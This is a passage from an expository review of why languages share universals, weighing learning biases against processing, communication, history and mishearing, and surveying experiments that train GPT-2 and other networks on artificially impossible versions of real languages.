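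This result shows that people attend to more than the sequence of words, but it doesn't show where their knowledge comes from. English also keeps adjectives closer to the noun than numerals are, so the participants could have learned the grouping from English. George Mason University's announcement of the study describes the participants as transferring knowledge of the structure of English. Thai speakers later showed a similar preference, but Thai has the same grouping.

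A better test requires people whose language breaks the pattern. In 2024 Alexander Martin, David Adger and colleagues tested speakers of Kîîtharaka, a Kenyan language that puts the demonstrative next to the noun and the adjective last. These speakers had preferences similar to those of English speakers, so the preference doesn't have to come from the word order of one's native language. However, the study covered only one of the languages that break the pattern.

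People also show this preference in silent gesture experiments, where participants who know no sign language convey meanings with their hands alone. When Culbertson, Schouwstra and Kirby asked English speakers to convey meanings like "these four spotted toothbrushes", the speakers tended to put the gesture for the pattern closer to the object than the gesture for its location. But they did not tend to put all the modifiers on the same side of the object, so the preference for harmony was absent when there was no language to learn.

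### Learning a language or making one up

Holtz, Kirby and Culbertson (2025), in *With or Without a System*, studied how people order adjectives and possessors relative to nouns. More languages put adjectives after the noun than before it (879 against 373), but more put possessors before the noun than after it (685 against 468). English speakers showed the same two tendencies when they improvised gestures. When they learned an existing gesture system, they learned its order whether or not it matched these tendencies. The two orders may therefore be common because people prefer them when inventing new ways to express something, even if learners find other orders just as easy.

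In *Category-specific and system-wide preferences in competition*, Holtz, Culbertson and Kirby (2026) tested whether these preferences compete with harmony during learning. They showed 211 English speakers videos of a person signing phrases such as "striped book" and "vampire's book". Each type of phrase appeared in its main order 75% of the time. In the test, participants saw a picture and chose between two videos that differed only in the order of the gestures.

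Participants learned only one of the four combinations better than average, the one with both the adjective and the possessor before the noun, as in English. The researchers estimated that a typical participant in that group chose the main order nearly 90% of the time, compared with about 73% in the group that mostly saw the noun first. A preference for harmony should have helped both groups. The combination that people favour when improvising did no better than the others. Using gestures is supposed to limit the influence of a participant's native language, but it evidently did not remove that influence here.

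This experiment doesn't refute the earlier ones, because it used possessors instead of numerals and asked people to recognise an order rather than produce it. Surveys also give less reason to expect harmony between adjectives and possessors. In one sample, 342 languages put both after the noun, and another 342 put adjectives after it and possessors before it. But the result means researchers cannot assume that a preference for harmony will appear in every learning task.

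A pattern that people favor in experiments can still be rare among the world's languages. When Dutch and Turkish speakers improvise gestures, they tend to put the verb last for actions like throwing, but before the object for events like hearing or dreaming. According to Holtz and colleagues, linguists have found a productive rule of this kind only in Brazilian Sign Language and Nicaraguan Sign Language. Holtz and colleagues suggest that learners' preference for one consistent order could remove the distinction from a language over time. But they also summarize a 2022 study in which people learned gesture systems with this distinction better than systems that reversed it.

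### Rules that count words

The word orders in these experiments all occur in some language, but researchers have also taught people rules that linguists consider impossible. In a 2003 brain-imaging study by Mariacristina Musso and colleagues, German speakers learned real rules of Italian or Japanese and invented rules that used the same vocabulary. One invented rule put the negative word after the third word of the sentence, and another formed questions by reversing the order of all the words. As participants learned, activity in Broca's area increased only for the real rules.

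Linguists often cite this as evidence that the brain does not treat counting rules as language. But Futrell and Mahowald (2026), in *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!*, observe that participants learned the impossible Italian about as accurately and as fast as the real language. The two findings are compatible, because people could reach the same score in different ways, but they support different conclusions about universals. If languages lack counting rules because people can't learn them, participants should have learned the impossible Italian less accurately. A defender of the learning explanation has to add that success at a short task is unlike acquiring a language, or that children would fail where these adults succeeded, and the study tested neither claim.

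The difference in brain activity might also reflect transfer from the participants' native language. They had all spoken German for decades, and German rules refer to phrases, so Broca's area might respond more to the real rules because they resemble rules it has long processed. For noun-phrase order, researchers could answer this objection by studying speakers of French or Kîîtharaka. They can't do the same for counting rules, because if the universal is true, nobody speaks a language that has them.

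In the 1990s, the linguists Neil Smith and Ianthi-Maria Tsimpli and their colleagues taught two languages to Christopher, a man who could translate from more than fifteen languages but scored poorly on many non-verbal tests and couldn't live independently. One was Berber, a North African language, and the other was Epun, an invented language with some impossible rules. If people learn impossible rules by general problem-solving, Christopher should have had more trouble with them than a comparison group of students.

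Christopher learned Berber readily. In Epun, he struggled with negation expressed only by changing the word order, while the students coped with it, as predicted. But neither Christopher nor the students worked out another Epun rule, which marked emphasis by adding an ending to the third word of the sentence. The students' failure suggests that people may not look for counting rules when they think they are learning a language. The clearest counting rule therefore did not distinguish Christopher from people with ordinary problem-solving abilities. The evidence also comes from one very unusual man, so it could reflect something peculiar to him.

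### Determiners and sound patterns

Semanticists have proposed that determiners, words like "every", "some" and "most", are conservative in all languages. For example, to check whether every girl is on the beach, one needs to look only at the girls, not at anyone else there. Determiners without this property are easy to define, and if children couldn't learn them, that would explain the universal.

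In 2013, Tim Hunter and Jeffrey Lidz tested whether children learn conservative meanings more easily by teaching five-year-olds the invented word "gleeb". For ten children, "gleeb girls are on the beach" had a conservative meaning, that not all of the girls were on the beach. For ten others, it had a nonconservative meaning, that not all of those on the beach were girls. After seeing examples, each child sorted five pictures by whether the sentence was true. Children taught the conservative meaning sorted 82% correctly, and the others 62%, which was not reliably better than guessing.

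The difference was one picture per child in two very small groups. When Jennifer Spenader and Jill de Villiers repeated the experiment with children and adults, they did not find the advantage for conservative meanings. The universal may still be true, but these experiments provide little evidence that it comes from what children can learn.

Studies of sound patterns are more numerous, and their results are more mixed. In vowel harmony, the vowels of a word share some property, such as whether the speaker rounds the lips. This pattern is phonetically natural because the mouth position for one vowel tends to carry over to the next. The opposite rule, which makes neighbouring vowels differ, is just as simple to state but much rarer. Comparing how easily people learn the two rules can therefore test whether naturalness helps learning when simplicity is equal.

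In 2003 Anne Pycha and colleagues compared how well adults learned vowel harmony, in which a suffix's vowel must resemble the stem's, and disharmony, in which it must differ. Adults learned the two rules about equally well, and both better than an arbitrary rule. In 2006 Colin Wilson found stronger evidence that naturalness affects learning. Adults who learned to change "k" to "ch" before "e" also made the change before "i", where it is more natural, but those who learned it before "i" did not extend it to "e".

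In a 2012 review of such experiments, Elliott Moreton and Joe Pater found consistent evidence that people learn simpler sound patterns more easily, but only weak evidence that they learn natural patterns more easily than equally simple unnatural ones. The evidence for natural patterns has since improved. Holtz and colleagues cite more recent experiments in which participants preferred vowel harmony to its opposite. The advantage is probably small, though, since so many experiments did not detect it. It might still help make natural patterns common if transmission amplifies it, but they could also be common because everyday pronunciation keeps creating them.

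## Other causes of universals: processing, communication and history

Even if learners prefer a pattern, something else may have made it common. People have to produce and understand sentences as well as learn them, they need to be understood, and they inherit their words and sounds from earlier speakers. Each of these causes could falsify the fourth premise, that nothing besides learning accounts for the pattern. We can also derive some predictions from each cause that do not follow from a learning bias.

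### The distance between related words

A listener who hears "Tom gave the books away" has to connect "gave" with both "books" and "away". When the object is long, "away" can go at either end of it:

- "Tom gave the books that his sister bought away."
- "Tom gave away the books that his sister bought."

In the first sentence, "books" is two words after "gave" and "away" is seven words after it, a total of nine. In the second, the distances are three and one, a total of four. All other linked words are equally far apart in both.

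The dependency length of a sentence is the sum of the distances between its grammatically linked words. Gibson explains harmony by the difficulty of connecting distant words, which is the basis of his Dependency Locality Theory. The usual reason given for this difficulty is that people must keep the first word in memory until they reach the second. *Syntactic Complexity Phenomena Are Better Explained Without Empty Elements Mediating Long‐Distance Dependencies* cites support from English reading times and from brain activity in people listening to stories.

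The theory predicts that English speakers will put short phrases before long ones, as in the second sentence, and that speakers of verb-final languages will put long phrases before short ones. Suppose a six-word phrase and a two-word phrase both come before the verb, and each has its head at the end. If the long phrase comes first, the two heads are three words and one word from the verb. If the short phrase comes first, they are seven words and one word away. Speakers of both kinds of language show the predicted preferences. Since both orders are grammatical, a bias towards learning certain grammars would not predict which one speakers choose.

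The linguist John Hawkins used the same reasoning in 1994 to explain harmony. He proposed that people understand a phrase more easily if a short stretch of words reveals all its parts, and that the orders speakers already favour gradually become fixed in grammar. The table gives the number of words from the verb to the adposition, including both.

| | Preposition | Postposition |
|---|---|---|
| Verb first | "went to the old school": 2 | "went the old school to": 5 |
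| Verb last | "to the old school went": 5 | "the old school to went": 2 |

On this account, harmony should be strongest where the dependents are long. A relative clause on the wrong side of a noun can put many words between the noun and its verb, but an adjective usually adds only one. This fits Dryer's finding that the order of verb and object correlates with the position of relative clauses but not of adjectives. A learning bias towards one rule for all heads would also predict a correlation with the position of adjectives, which Dryer did not find.

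Inside the noun phrase, however, short distances do not favour harmony. In "three red birds", the modifiers are two words and one word from the noun, a total of three. In "red birds three", both are next to the noun, a total of two. Yet about 79% of languages put adjectives and numerals on the same side, and children in experiments preferred that arrangement even when their own language lacked it. A learning bias explains this preference better than distance does, though distance is a serious alternative explanation for the harmony between verbs and adpositions.

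In 2015, Futrell, Mahowald and Gibson compared sentences from 37 languages with random reorderings of the same sentences. In every language, the real sentences had shorter dependencies on average. The reduction was smaller in strongly verb-final languages such as Japanese and Turkish, so shortness cannot be the only influence on word order. Such comparisons also do not prove that a pressure for short dependencies caused word-order harmony, because harmony that arose for another reason would also shorten dependencies.

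### Grammars that are easy to predict and to parse

In *Universals of word order reflect optimization of grammars for efficient communication*, Hahn, Jurafsky and Futrell (2020) tested whether a balance between ease for the speaker and clarity for the listener could produce Greenberg's correlations. They used about 700,000 sentences from 51 languages, annotated with the grammatical links between words. In their model, a grammar assigns a number between −1 and 1 to each of 37 kinds of link. A negative number puts the dependent before its head, and a positive one puts it after. They could rewrite a whole language in a different word order by applying a new grammar to its annotated sentences.

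They then measured the efficiency of each grammar as

efficiency = I[U, T] − λH[U]

The first term, parseability, is how much information an utterance U gives about its grammatical structure T. The second contains the entropy H[U], the average surprisal of the utterances, which is low when they are predictable. Setting λ to 0.9 gave the two terms roughly equal weight. Neural networks trained on the rewritten text estimated both quantities.

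Hahn and his co-authors compared the real grammars of 51 languages with 50 random grammars for each language, measuring parseability and predictability. Every real grammar did better than its random counterparts on at least one measure, 90% on parseability and 80% on predictability. They then searched for the most efficient grammars, creating four with verb-object order and four with object-verb order for each language. These reproduced all eight of the Greenberg correlations tested, including those between verb order and the position of adpositions, possessors and relative clauses. Grammars optimised for only one of the two measures did not reproduce all eight.

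The efficient grammars also had shorter dependencies than the random ones, although the measures of predictability and parseability include neither dependency length nor a memory limit. Short dependencies may therefore be a by-product of making sentences predictable and easy to parse.

Efficiency in this sense partly overlaps with learnability. Reordering the words in sentences leaves the sentences' true entropy unchanged unless different sentences become identical, so some of the measured difference in predictability presumably reflects how well the networks learned each order. Hahn and colleagues take no position on whether languages become efficient through speakers' choices or through biases in acquisition.

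### A limit on sequential prediction

Futrell and Hahn (2025), in *Linguistic structure from a bottleneck on sequential information processing*, start from a single constraint, that people can use only a limited amount of what they have just heard to predict what comes next. They measure the demand a language makes by its predictive information, the amount of information about the past that a perfect predictor would need:

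E = Σ (hₙ − h)

Here hₙ is the average surprisal of a symbol given the n − 1 symbols before it, h is the limit of hₙ as n grows, and the sum is over all n ≥ 1.

Suppose symbols have an average surprisal of 3 bits without context and 2 bits with it. If all the useful information is in the symbol just before, only h₁ is above 2 bits, and the predictive information E is 1 bit. If the useful symbol is three places back, h₁, h₂ and h₃ are all 3 bits, and E is 3 bits. Keeping predictive information low therefore favours information locality, in which words that predict one another stand close together.

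The researchers showed by simulation that the same constraint favours words with separate meanings. Their artificial languages used three-letter strings to describe the results of three coin flips. When the coins were independent, predictive information was lowest in languages that gave each coin its own letter. When two coins were strongly correlated, it was lowest in a language that described the pair with a code that couldn't be split into a part for each coin. Similarly, "cats" has a separate ending for number, but no separate parts for fur and whiskers, which usually occur together.

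Real languages fit the prediction in several ways. In 61 languages, the sounds of words had lower predictive information than scrambled versions of the same words, such as "sefdat" for "fasted". Among the possible orders of determiner, numeral, adjective and noun, which Greenberg's Universal 20 concerns, those with lower predictive information tended to occur in more groups of related languages, with a correlation of −0.69.

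But a sequence has the same predictive information forwards and backwards. The order "houses these five large", which Greenberg found in Kikuyu, is the reverse of "large five these houses", which he thought no language had. The theory gives both orders the same score, so it cannot explain why one exists and the other apparently does not.

It also does not show how languages came to have low predictive information. Futrell and Hahn point out that a learner who has trouble with long-distance relationships would in effect be biased towards such languages. Efficient conversation could favour them too.

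### Colour words

Explanations based on communication have had particular success with colour words. Zaslavsky, Kemp and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient human-like semantic representations via the Information Bottleneck principle*, treat a colour vocabulary as a compromise between complexity and accuracy. Complexity, I(M; W), is the amount of information a word W carries about the speaker's mental representation M of a colour. Accuracy, I(W; U), measures how well the word lets a listener recover what the speaker had in mind about the colour U. An efficient vocabulary makes

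I(M; W) − βI(W; U)

as small as possible, where a larger β gives more weight to accuracy.

A vocabulary with a single word for all colours has a complexity of zero. Two equally frequent words with a sharp boundary between them have a complexity of 1 bit, and eight such words have a complexity of 3 bits. At any complexity, words that group similar shades are more accurate than words that group unrelated ones. Zaslavsky and colleagues found that colour vocabularies across languages are close to the best compromise between complexity and accuracy, and that changing β alone produces artificial vocabularies similar to many real ones. The theory therefore predicts how languages differ as well as what they share. A learning bias towards simplicity would, on its own, favour a single word for all colours.

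These results do not rule out learning, since invented colour systems also came to resemble real ones in transmission chains where nobody had to communicate. In *Communicating artificial neural networks develop efficient color-naming systems*, Chaabouni, Kharitonov and colleagues (2021) found that networks that had to tell colours apart in a game developed naming systems with a human-like balance of complexity and accuracy. They concluded that efficient colour naming does not depend on constraints specific to human biology. *Cultural evolution via iterated learning and communication explains efficient color naming systems* (2023) attributes efficient colour naming to learning and communication together.

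### Where adpositions come from

Languages may also become harmonic without anyone preferring harmony. Verkerk and colleagues describe how a verb meaning "give" can turn into an adposition meaning "for". If verbs come before their objects, "give John" becomes "for John", with a preposition. If verbs follow their objects, the result is a postposition. Other adpositions come from nouns with possessors. A phrase like "back of the house" can turn into "behind the house", while "the house's back" can give rise to a postposition. The new word keeps the position of the old one, so adpositions end up in harmony with the verbs or possessed nouns they came from.

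The linguist Sonia Cristofaro argues that explanations of universals should start from such sources rather than from the advantages of the result. A harmonic language may be easier to process or learn, but that alone does not show that ease helped create it. Sources can also explain exceptions, such as English "ago", which follows its noun phrase because it comes from a participle meaning "gone". "A year ago" was once "a year gone".

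If sources were the whole explanation, verb order would influence which adpositions a language acquires, but adpositions would not influence whether its verb order changes. A general preference for harmony predicts influence in both directions. The models of dependent change described earlier have a separate rate for each of these changes, so in principle they could be used to distinguish the two explanations.

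Historical origins seem less able to explain why verb-object order correlates with the position of relative clauses, since neither construction obviously develops from the other. They also don't settle what happens after a language changes its verb order. If speakers soon replaced their old postpositions, they would probably have a preference for harmony, but no such preference would be needed if the postpositions survived until new verbs or nouns happened to turn into prepositions.

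The same uncertainty affects the order of suffixes. In Hungarian *embereknek* ("to the people"), the plural ending *-ek* comes before the case ending *-nek*, as in many other languages. *Morpheme Ordering Across Languages Reflects Optimization for Processing Efficiency* reports that real suffix orders in six languages closely match orders optimised for ease of processing. But suffixes often develop from separate words, so their order might preserve the order those words once had.

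### Patterns that come from mishearing

The phonetician John Ohala traced many sound changes to listeners' mistakes. Speakers pronounce "k" further forward in the mouth before "i", which makes it sound more like "ch". Listeners usually allow for this, but one who doesn't may think the speaker intended "ch" and then say "ch" too. English "chin" once began with a "k", as German *Kinn* still does. In listening experiments, people mistake "ki" for "chi" more often than the reverse.

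This difference can make a pattern common even if learners have no preference. Suppose 10% of learners whose community says "ki" hear it as "chi", while only 1% make the opposite mistake, and all of them repeat what they heard. In the long run, the share of "chi" will be 0.10 / (0.10 + 0.01), or about 91%. If the learners were samplers who knew these error rates and corrected for them, the share would settle at their prior of 50%. Ohala's explanation therefore depends on listeners failing to correct their mistakes. Juliette Blevins extended it in *Evolutionary Phonology* (2004), arguing that many sound patterns are common because the changes that produce them are common.

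In 2008 Elliott Moreton distinguished analytic bias from channel bias. An analytic bias makes some patterns easier to learn than others, even from accurate data. A channel bias is a systematic error in transmission between speaker and listener, which distorts the data the learner hears. In the Bayesian models, only analytic bias belongs in the prior.

Moreton looked for analytic bias by comparing two patterns with similar channel bias. In the first, a vowel's height (how high the tongue is) depends on the height of a neighbouring vowel. In the second, it depends on whether the next consonant is voiced, like "d", or voiceless, like "t". Phonetic measurements suggested that ordinary pronunciation pushes languages towards both patterns about equally, yet the first is much more common, and English speakers learned it better in an experiment. Channel bias alone would not predict either result,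 though it may still explain why phonetically natural patterns are common.

### Learners who make a language more efficient

Spanish speakers say *Pepe ve la película* ("Pepe sees the film") but *Pepe ve a la actriz* ("Pepe sees the actress"), with an extra *a* before the human object. Many languages have similar rules, which linguists call differential case marking. A film cannot see Pepe but an actress can, so the marker appears where a listener might need it to tell who sees whom. This pattern looks like an effect of communication, though Fedzechkina, Jaeger and Newport (2012), in *Language learners restructure their input to facilitate efficient communication*, seemed to find it in people who were only learning a language.

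Their participants spent four days learning an invented language in which the verb came last and the subject and object could come in either order. The marker *kah* followed 60% of objects. When the subject and object were both human, participants correctly identified who did what 88% of the time with the marker, but only 53% of the time, about chance, without it. When they described new scenes, they used *kah* more often for human objects than for inanimate ones, although the language they had heard marked both equally often.

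In a second experiment, the marker followed subjects instead of objects. Participants at first used it more for human subjects, but by the last day they used it more for inanimate ones, which are less typical subjects. A tendency to pay more attention to people than to things would not explain that change. Participants also could not have copied the rule from English, which doesn't mark nouns for case.

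Fedzechkina and colleagues analysed 20 participants in each experiment, so the evidence was limited. They excluded another 14 who had used the marker either always or never on the last day. Always using the marker and never using it are also the simplest rules, so the exclusions may have hidden a competing bias towards simplicity. The researchers were also unsure of the mechanism. Learners might prefer efficient languages, or they might misremember unmarked sentences and so overestimate how often unusual objects had a marker.

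Smith and Culbertson (2020), in *Communicative pressures shape language during communication (not learning)*, adapted the experiment and found the effect only when participants used the language to communicate with a simulated partner, not in learning alone. Lian, Bisazza and Verhoef (2025), in *Simulating the Emergence of Differential Case Marking with Communicating Neural-Network Agents*, note that Smith and Culbertson's study had more than 300 participants. They also describe a weakness in the original design, in which half of the ten nouns for people appeared only as subjects and half only as objects, so a learner could in principle have known who did what without any marker. In their own simulations, neural networks developed differential marking when they communicated, but not when they only learned. The evidence now favours communication as the cause.

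Production effort also matters. In *Production efficiency can cause grammatical change*, Fedzechkina and Jaeger (2020) varied how much extra effort a case marker required. Learners of a language with flexible word order used more markers than learners of one with fixed order, but only when the markers took more effort to produce. People also keep learning from their partners in real conversations, so an effect that appears only in conversation may still involve learning.

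Differential marking may also have more than one cause. Deng, Xu and Steinert-Threlkeld (2026), in *Differences in Typological Alignment in Language Models' Treatment of Differential Argument Marking*, trained language models on altered English with various marking rules. For rules that depended on a single noun phrase, the models averaged 85% accuracy when the marker went with unusual subjects or objects and 68% when it went with usual ones. The models had no strong preference for marking objects over subjects, although human languages have one. Deng and colleagues suggest that the human preference for marking objects comes from conversation. They cite a historical account in which object markers first showed that a sentence was about its object and later became a fixed part of the grammar.

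### Findings that would favour one cause

Because causes can combine, the most useful tests are those where they predict different results.

| Cause | Findings that would favour it | Findings that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Learning bias | Learners with different native languages shift towards the pattern, even in short phrases and with nobody to talk to | Learners reproduce the rare pattern as readily as the common one when their input is inconsistent |
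| Processing | The preference grows with the length of phrases and reverses between verb-first and verb-last languages | The preference is equally strong when all the orders are equally easy to process |
| Communication | The pattern appears when listeners might misunderstand and weakens when the context makes the meaning clear | Learners create the pattern just as often when they never communicate |
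| Historical sources | New forms keep the position of the words they came from, even where this breaks harmony | Languages abandon inherited orders that break harmony before new forms have developed |
| Mishearing | The frequency of sound changes matches how often listeners confuse the sounds | Patterns with equally strong sources in pronunciation differ greatly in frequency |

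## Training language models on impossible languages

Experiments with people have not settled whether anyone could acquire a language with counting rules. Researchers have also tried to teach impossible languages to neural networks, largely in response to the newspaper essay *The False Promise of ChatGPT*. In it, Chomsky, Roberts and Watumull (2023) wrote that language models "learn humanly possible and humanly impossible languages with equal facility". In their view, Universal Grammar limits the languages people can learn, while nothing comparable limits a model. If they are right, models lack whatever bias keeps counting rules out of human languages.

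The essay supported this claim with a link to a single experiment. In *Priorless Recurrent Networks Learn Curiously*, Mitchell and Bowers (2020) trained a recurrent network, an older type of language model that reads one word at a time and carries forward a summary of what it has read. They used about 90 million words of English Wikipedia, in the original and in three altered versions. Each altered sentence had a marker, shown here as #, at a random point and stopped following English after it.

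- In the reversed version, the rest of the sentence ran backwards. "The man whose dog barks likes apples" could become "The man whose dog # apples likes barks".
- In the repeated version, a random word occurred 23 times before the sentence resumed.
- In the shuffled version, a fixed random list paired every word with another, and the partners replaced the words after the marker. The same sentence could become "The man whose dog # and copy Simpson".

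Mitchell and Bowers trained each network for 40 passes through the text, then tested whether it gave the higher probability to the correct form of a verb, singular or plural, when the marker came between the verb and its subject. The networks trained on ordinary English and those trained on the reversed version were both right 79.3% of the time, compared with 75.6% for the shuffled version and 73.2% for the repeated one. None of the differences was statistically significant.

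These averages come from only four or five training runs per version. The standard error for the repeated version was 4.6 percentage points, so the experiment could have missed a real disadvantage of several points. It also tested only one grammatical skill, and only at the end of training, so it could not show whether some versions took longer to learn. It did show that a network can handle agreement about as well in sentences unlike those of any human language as in ordinary ones.

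### Why researchers start with untrained models

A finished chatbot has already trained on trillions of words of real languages. If it had trouble with a counting rule, the cause could be that text rather than a preference it had before training. Experiments on finished models therefore don't isolate such preferences. In *Large Language Model probabilities cannot reliably distinguish between possible and impossible language*, Evelina Leivada and colleagues measured the surprisal of sentences in eight finished models. They compared "a glass of cold water" with the ungrammatical "a glass of water cold", the odd "a glass of cold tears" and the nonsensical "a glass of cold laptops". Sentences like the "tears" example had about the same surprisal as the ungrammatical ones, and sentences like the "laptops" example had higher surprisal.

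Leivada and colleagues concluded that high surprisal does not identify a sentence as ungrammatical. But "water cold" breaks only a rule of English, and Spanish puts most adjectives after the noun, so the result is little evidence about which languages a model could have learned.

To study learning itself, researchers train models from scratch on counterfactual corpora. They keep the models small, partly because they need to train so many. The original and altered texts can carry exactly the same information if the alteration is reversible. Futrell, who worked on the best-known of these studies, said in Quanta Magazine's *Can AI Models Show Us How People Learn?* (2025) that an all-powerful predictor would find such languages equally easy. Any difference in difficulty must therefore come from the learner.

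### Twelve impossible versions of English

Julie Kallini began that study as a new graduate student at Stanford, after noticing that Mitchell and Bowers had tested only an older type of network. Current language models are transformers, which can use all the earlier words in a passage at once. According to Quanta Magazine, many of Kallini's fellow computer scientists expected a transformer to learn any language.

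Kallini and colleagues trained GPT-2 small, a transformer with 124 million adjustable numbers, on BabyLM. This collection of about 100 million words is meant to approximate what an English-speaking child might encounter. GPT-2 splits rarer words into several tokens, so "bookshelf" becomes "books", "he" and "lf". Most of the rules rearrange these tokens instead of whole words. The table shows each kind of rule applied to "He cleans his very messy bookshelf."

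| Language | Rule | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Random shuffle | A new random order for every sentence | cleans He messy books he lf very . his |
| Shuffle by length | One fixed order for all sentences with the same number of tokens | He messy . lf his very books cleans he |
| Local shuffle | One fixed order within each group of three tokens | his He cleans books very messy . he lf |
| Even-odd shuffle | Every other token first, then the rest | He his messy he . cleans very books lf |
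| Partial reversal | Reverse everything after a randomly placed R | He cleans his very messy books R . lf he |
| Full reversal | Add a randomly placed R and reverse everything | . lf he R books messy very his cleans He |
| Token hop | Mark a singular verb with S four tokens later | He clean his very messy books S he lf . |
| Word hop | Mark a singular verb with S four words later | He clean his very messy books he lf S . |

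There were three versions of the shuffle by length, and the local shuffle also came in groups of five and ten, making twelve languages in all. Each family had its own control. The control for the shuffles was ordinary English. The control for the reversals was English with an R in the same random place, because a randomly placed marker is hard to predict whether or not the words after it are reversed. The control for the two counting languages was English with the marker directly after the verb, as in "He clean S his very messy bookshelf". The researchers trained five models on each language, starting from different random numbers, and tested them on 10,000 new sentences at intervals during training.

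Random shuffling produced the highest perplexity, followed by the three shuffles by length. The local shuffles came next, with lower perplexity for smaller groups. Groups of three and the even-odd shuffle came closest to ordinary English, which had the lowest perplexity throughout. The reversed languages were much closer to their control, and partial reversal had slightly lower perplexity than full reversal. The control for the counting languages also had the lowest perplexity, but the differences were minimal.

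Perplexity averages over all tokens, so it can hide a failure to learn one rule. Suppose one token in twenty is a verb marker, and a counting rule makes each marker 1 bit more surprising. Average surprisal then rises by only 0.05 bits, and perplexity by about 3.5%. Kallini and colleagues therefore measured the surprisal of the markers and found that it was lowest in the control language.

They also compared each marker with the word that would come next if the marker were missing. After "He clean", "his" should be much more surprising than S to a model that has learned the control language. This difference was larger in the control language than in either counting language. The models also learned where the markers belonged in the counting languages, but less well. They did better when the rule counted tokens than when it counted words. People are unlikely to share this preference, since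 they don't divide words the way GPT-2 does.

In a third experiment, the researchers examined the models' internal values to see how they chose between S and its plural counterpart, P. They ran a model on the beginning of a sentence with a singular subject, then on the same beginning with the subject made plural. They then copied the internal values at one position and one layer of the network from the plural run into the singular run. If the model now gave P a higher probability than S, those values must have carried the information that the subject was plural.

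In all three languages, this information was at the subject in roughly the first three layers and at the last token before the marker in later layers. The control models used it with nearly 100% accuracy after about 1,500 of the 3,000 training steps, earlier than the counting models did. GPT-2 therefore learned the counting rules more slowly than the natural rule, but in the same way. The brain scans by Musso and colleagues, by contrast, suggested that people learn real and impossible rules in different ways.

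The two sides summarise these results differently. In a later commentary, *Studies with impossible languages falsify LMs as models of human language*, Bowers and Mitchell (2025) count two kinds of language as hard for GPT-2, the random shuffle and the shuffles by length, and describe several others as almost as easy as English. Futrell and Mahowald, who co-authored the original study, answer that every impossible language was harder than English. Both descriptions fit the same curves, because GPT-2 always did better on the controls, but often only slightly. This refutes "equal facility" for GPT-2 if the phrase is taken literally, but it does not show that reversed or counting languages are anything like impossible for GPT-2 to learn.

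### The same test in twelve languages

English might be unusually easy for GPT-2 to learn, because researchers developed the model's design and settings mainly on English text. In *Anything Goes?*, Xiulin Yang and colleagues therefore trained it on 12 languages from four families, including Arabic, Chinese, Russian and Turkish. The texts were translations of the same million sentences, mostly from film subtitles and talks, and came to about 10 million words in English. Using translations kept any language from seeming harder just because its texts covered harder subjects.

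For each language they made nine altered versions. Seven used Kallini's shuffles, all except the random one, and the other two reversed either the whole sentence or each pair of neighbouring tokens. They did not test counting rules. As a check, they repeated Kallini's experiments on 10 million words of English and got the same ranking.

Yang and colleagues found that in 11 of the 12 languages, the original had a lower average perplexity than all nine altered versions at every point they measured. The exception was Italian, where swapping neighbouring tokens gave a slightly lower perplexity than the original, though the difference was not significant. The originals' advantage was clearest early in training. By the end, it was no longer significant for some comparisons, especially in French, Italian and Portuguese.

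The researchers then found that not every real language was easier than every impossible one. Russian, Turkish and Arabic each had a higher perplexity than English shuffled in groups of three. A simple classifier that used perplexity to separate real from impossible languages achieved an F1 score of 0.75, averaged over the two classes, where 1 is perfect. F1 combines how many members of a class the classifier finds with how many of its guesses for that class are right. A classifier that called every language impossible would score about 0.47, because there were nine impossible versions of each real language.

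Comparisons between languages are also less secure than comparisons within one, because perplexity depends on how a tokeniser divides the text, and the same tokeniser was used for every version of a given language. A sentence and its translation might each have a total surprisal of 60 bits. If one is divided into 10 tokens and the other into 12, they average 6 and 5 bits per token, which gives perplexities of 64 and 32. Chinese, the only language whose tokens were single characters, had the lowest perplexity in the study. An overlap in perplexity between real Arabic and shuffled English therefore need not mean that Arabic is less natural for the model.

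### Nine languages and a different answer

Ziv and colleagues (2026) used almost the same method and reached the opposite conclusion. They trained GPT-2 on about 90 million tokens of Wikipedia in each of nine languages: Danish, English, Finnish, French, German, Greek, Hebrew, Italian and Russian. They altered the text in six ways: a shuffle by length, a swap of neighbouring words, a partial reversal, a full reversal, a swap of the first and third words, and a marker placed three words after each verb. As in Kallini's study, the controls for the reversals and the verb marker contained the same markers in a harmless position.

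They averaged the difference in perplexity between each altered language and its control over the whole of training. In most cases the two curves nearly coincided. The control was easier in 28 of the 54 comparisons, about what chance would give. Swapping neighbouring words made eight of the nine languages harder, but full reversal and swapping the first and third words each made only two harder. The other three alterations together made the language harder in 16 of 27 cases. Even the shuffle by length, which had produced large gaps for Kallini and Yang, did not make every language harder.

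Full reversal is a questionable test of impossibility, because reversed English puts verbs after their objects and turns prepositions into postpositions, as Japanese does. Ziv and colleagues acknowledge that reversal leaves phrases intact, but call it impossible because it disrupts other principles, such as those governing what a pronoun can refer to. Even without the nine full reversals, the control would be easier in only 26 of 45 comparisons.

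They also compared the languages with one another and found that perplexity varied much more between languages than between versions of the same language. Every version of Russian and Italian, for example, was harder for GPT-2 than any version of the other seven languages. The perplexities therefore grouped each impossible language with the real language it came from, not with the other impossible ones. The same caution about comparing perplexity between languages applies here, especially since these Wikipedia texts were not translations of one another.

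### What could explain the conflict

| | Mitchell and Bowers | Kallini and colleagues | Yang and colleagues | Ziv and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training text | English Wikipedia, 90 million words | BabyLM, 100 million words of English | Parallel translations, 10 million words in English | Wikipedia, 90 million tokens in each of 9 languages |
| Tokens | Whole words | Pieces of words | Pieces of words (characters in Chinese) | Whole words |
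| Alterations | Reversal, repetition, shuffled vocabulary | Shuffles, reversals, counting rules | Shuffles, full reversal | Shuffles, reversals, a swap, a counting rule |
| Baseline | Original text | Original, with markers where needed | Original text | Original, with markers where needed |
| Runs per language | 4 or 5 | 5 | 3 | Apparently 1 |
| Measure | Verb agreement after training | Perplexity, surprisal of markers, internal values | Perplexity | Perplexity |
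| Result | No significant difference | Original always easier | Original easier in 11 of 12 languages | Original easier in 28 of 54 comparisons |

The choice of languages cannot fully explain the conflicting results, because the studies disagree even about English. Ziv and colleagues found fully reversed English easier than its control, while Kallini and colleagues found it harder. The amount of text is also an unlikely cause, since Yang and colleagues reproduced Kallini's ranking with a tenth of the data.

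Tokenisation is a better candidate. The two studies that found a consistent preference for real languages rearranged pieces of words, while the two that did not kept words whole. When "bookshelf" is split into "books", "he" and "lf", a model can easily predict the last piece from the first two. A shuffle that scatters the pieces across the sentence makes this harder, regardless of its effect on the grammar. Some of the difficulty of Kallini's shuffled languages may therefore come from broken words. This would not explain the results for word hop, which leaves every word intact. The type of text could also explain the difference between the studies, because both that kept words whole used Wikipedia. None of the four teams varied only the tokenisation.

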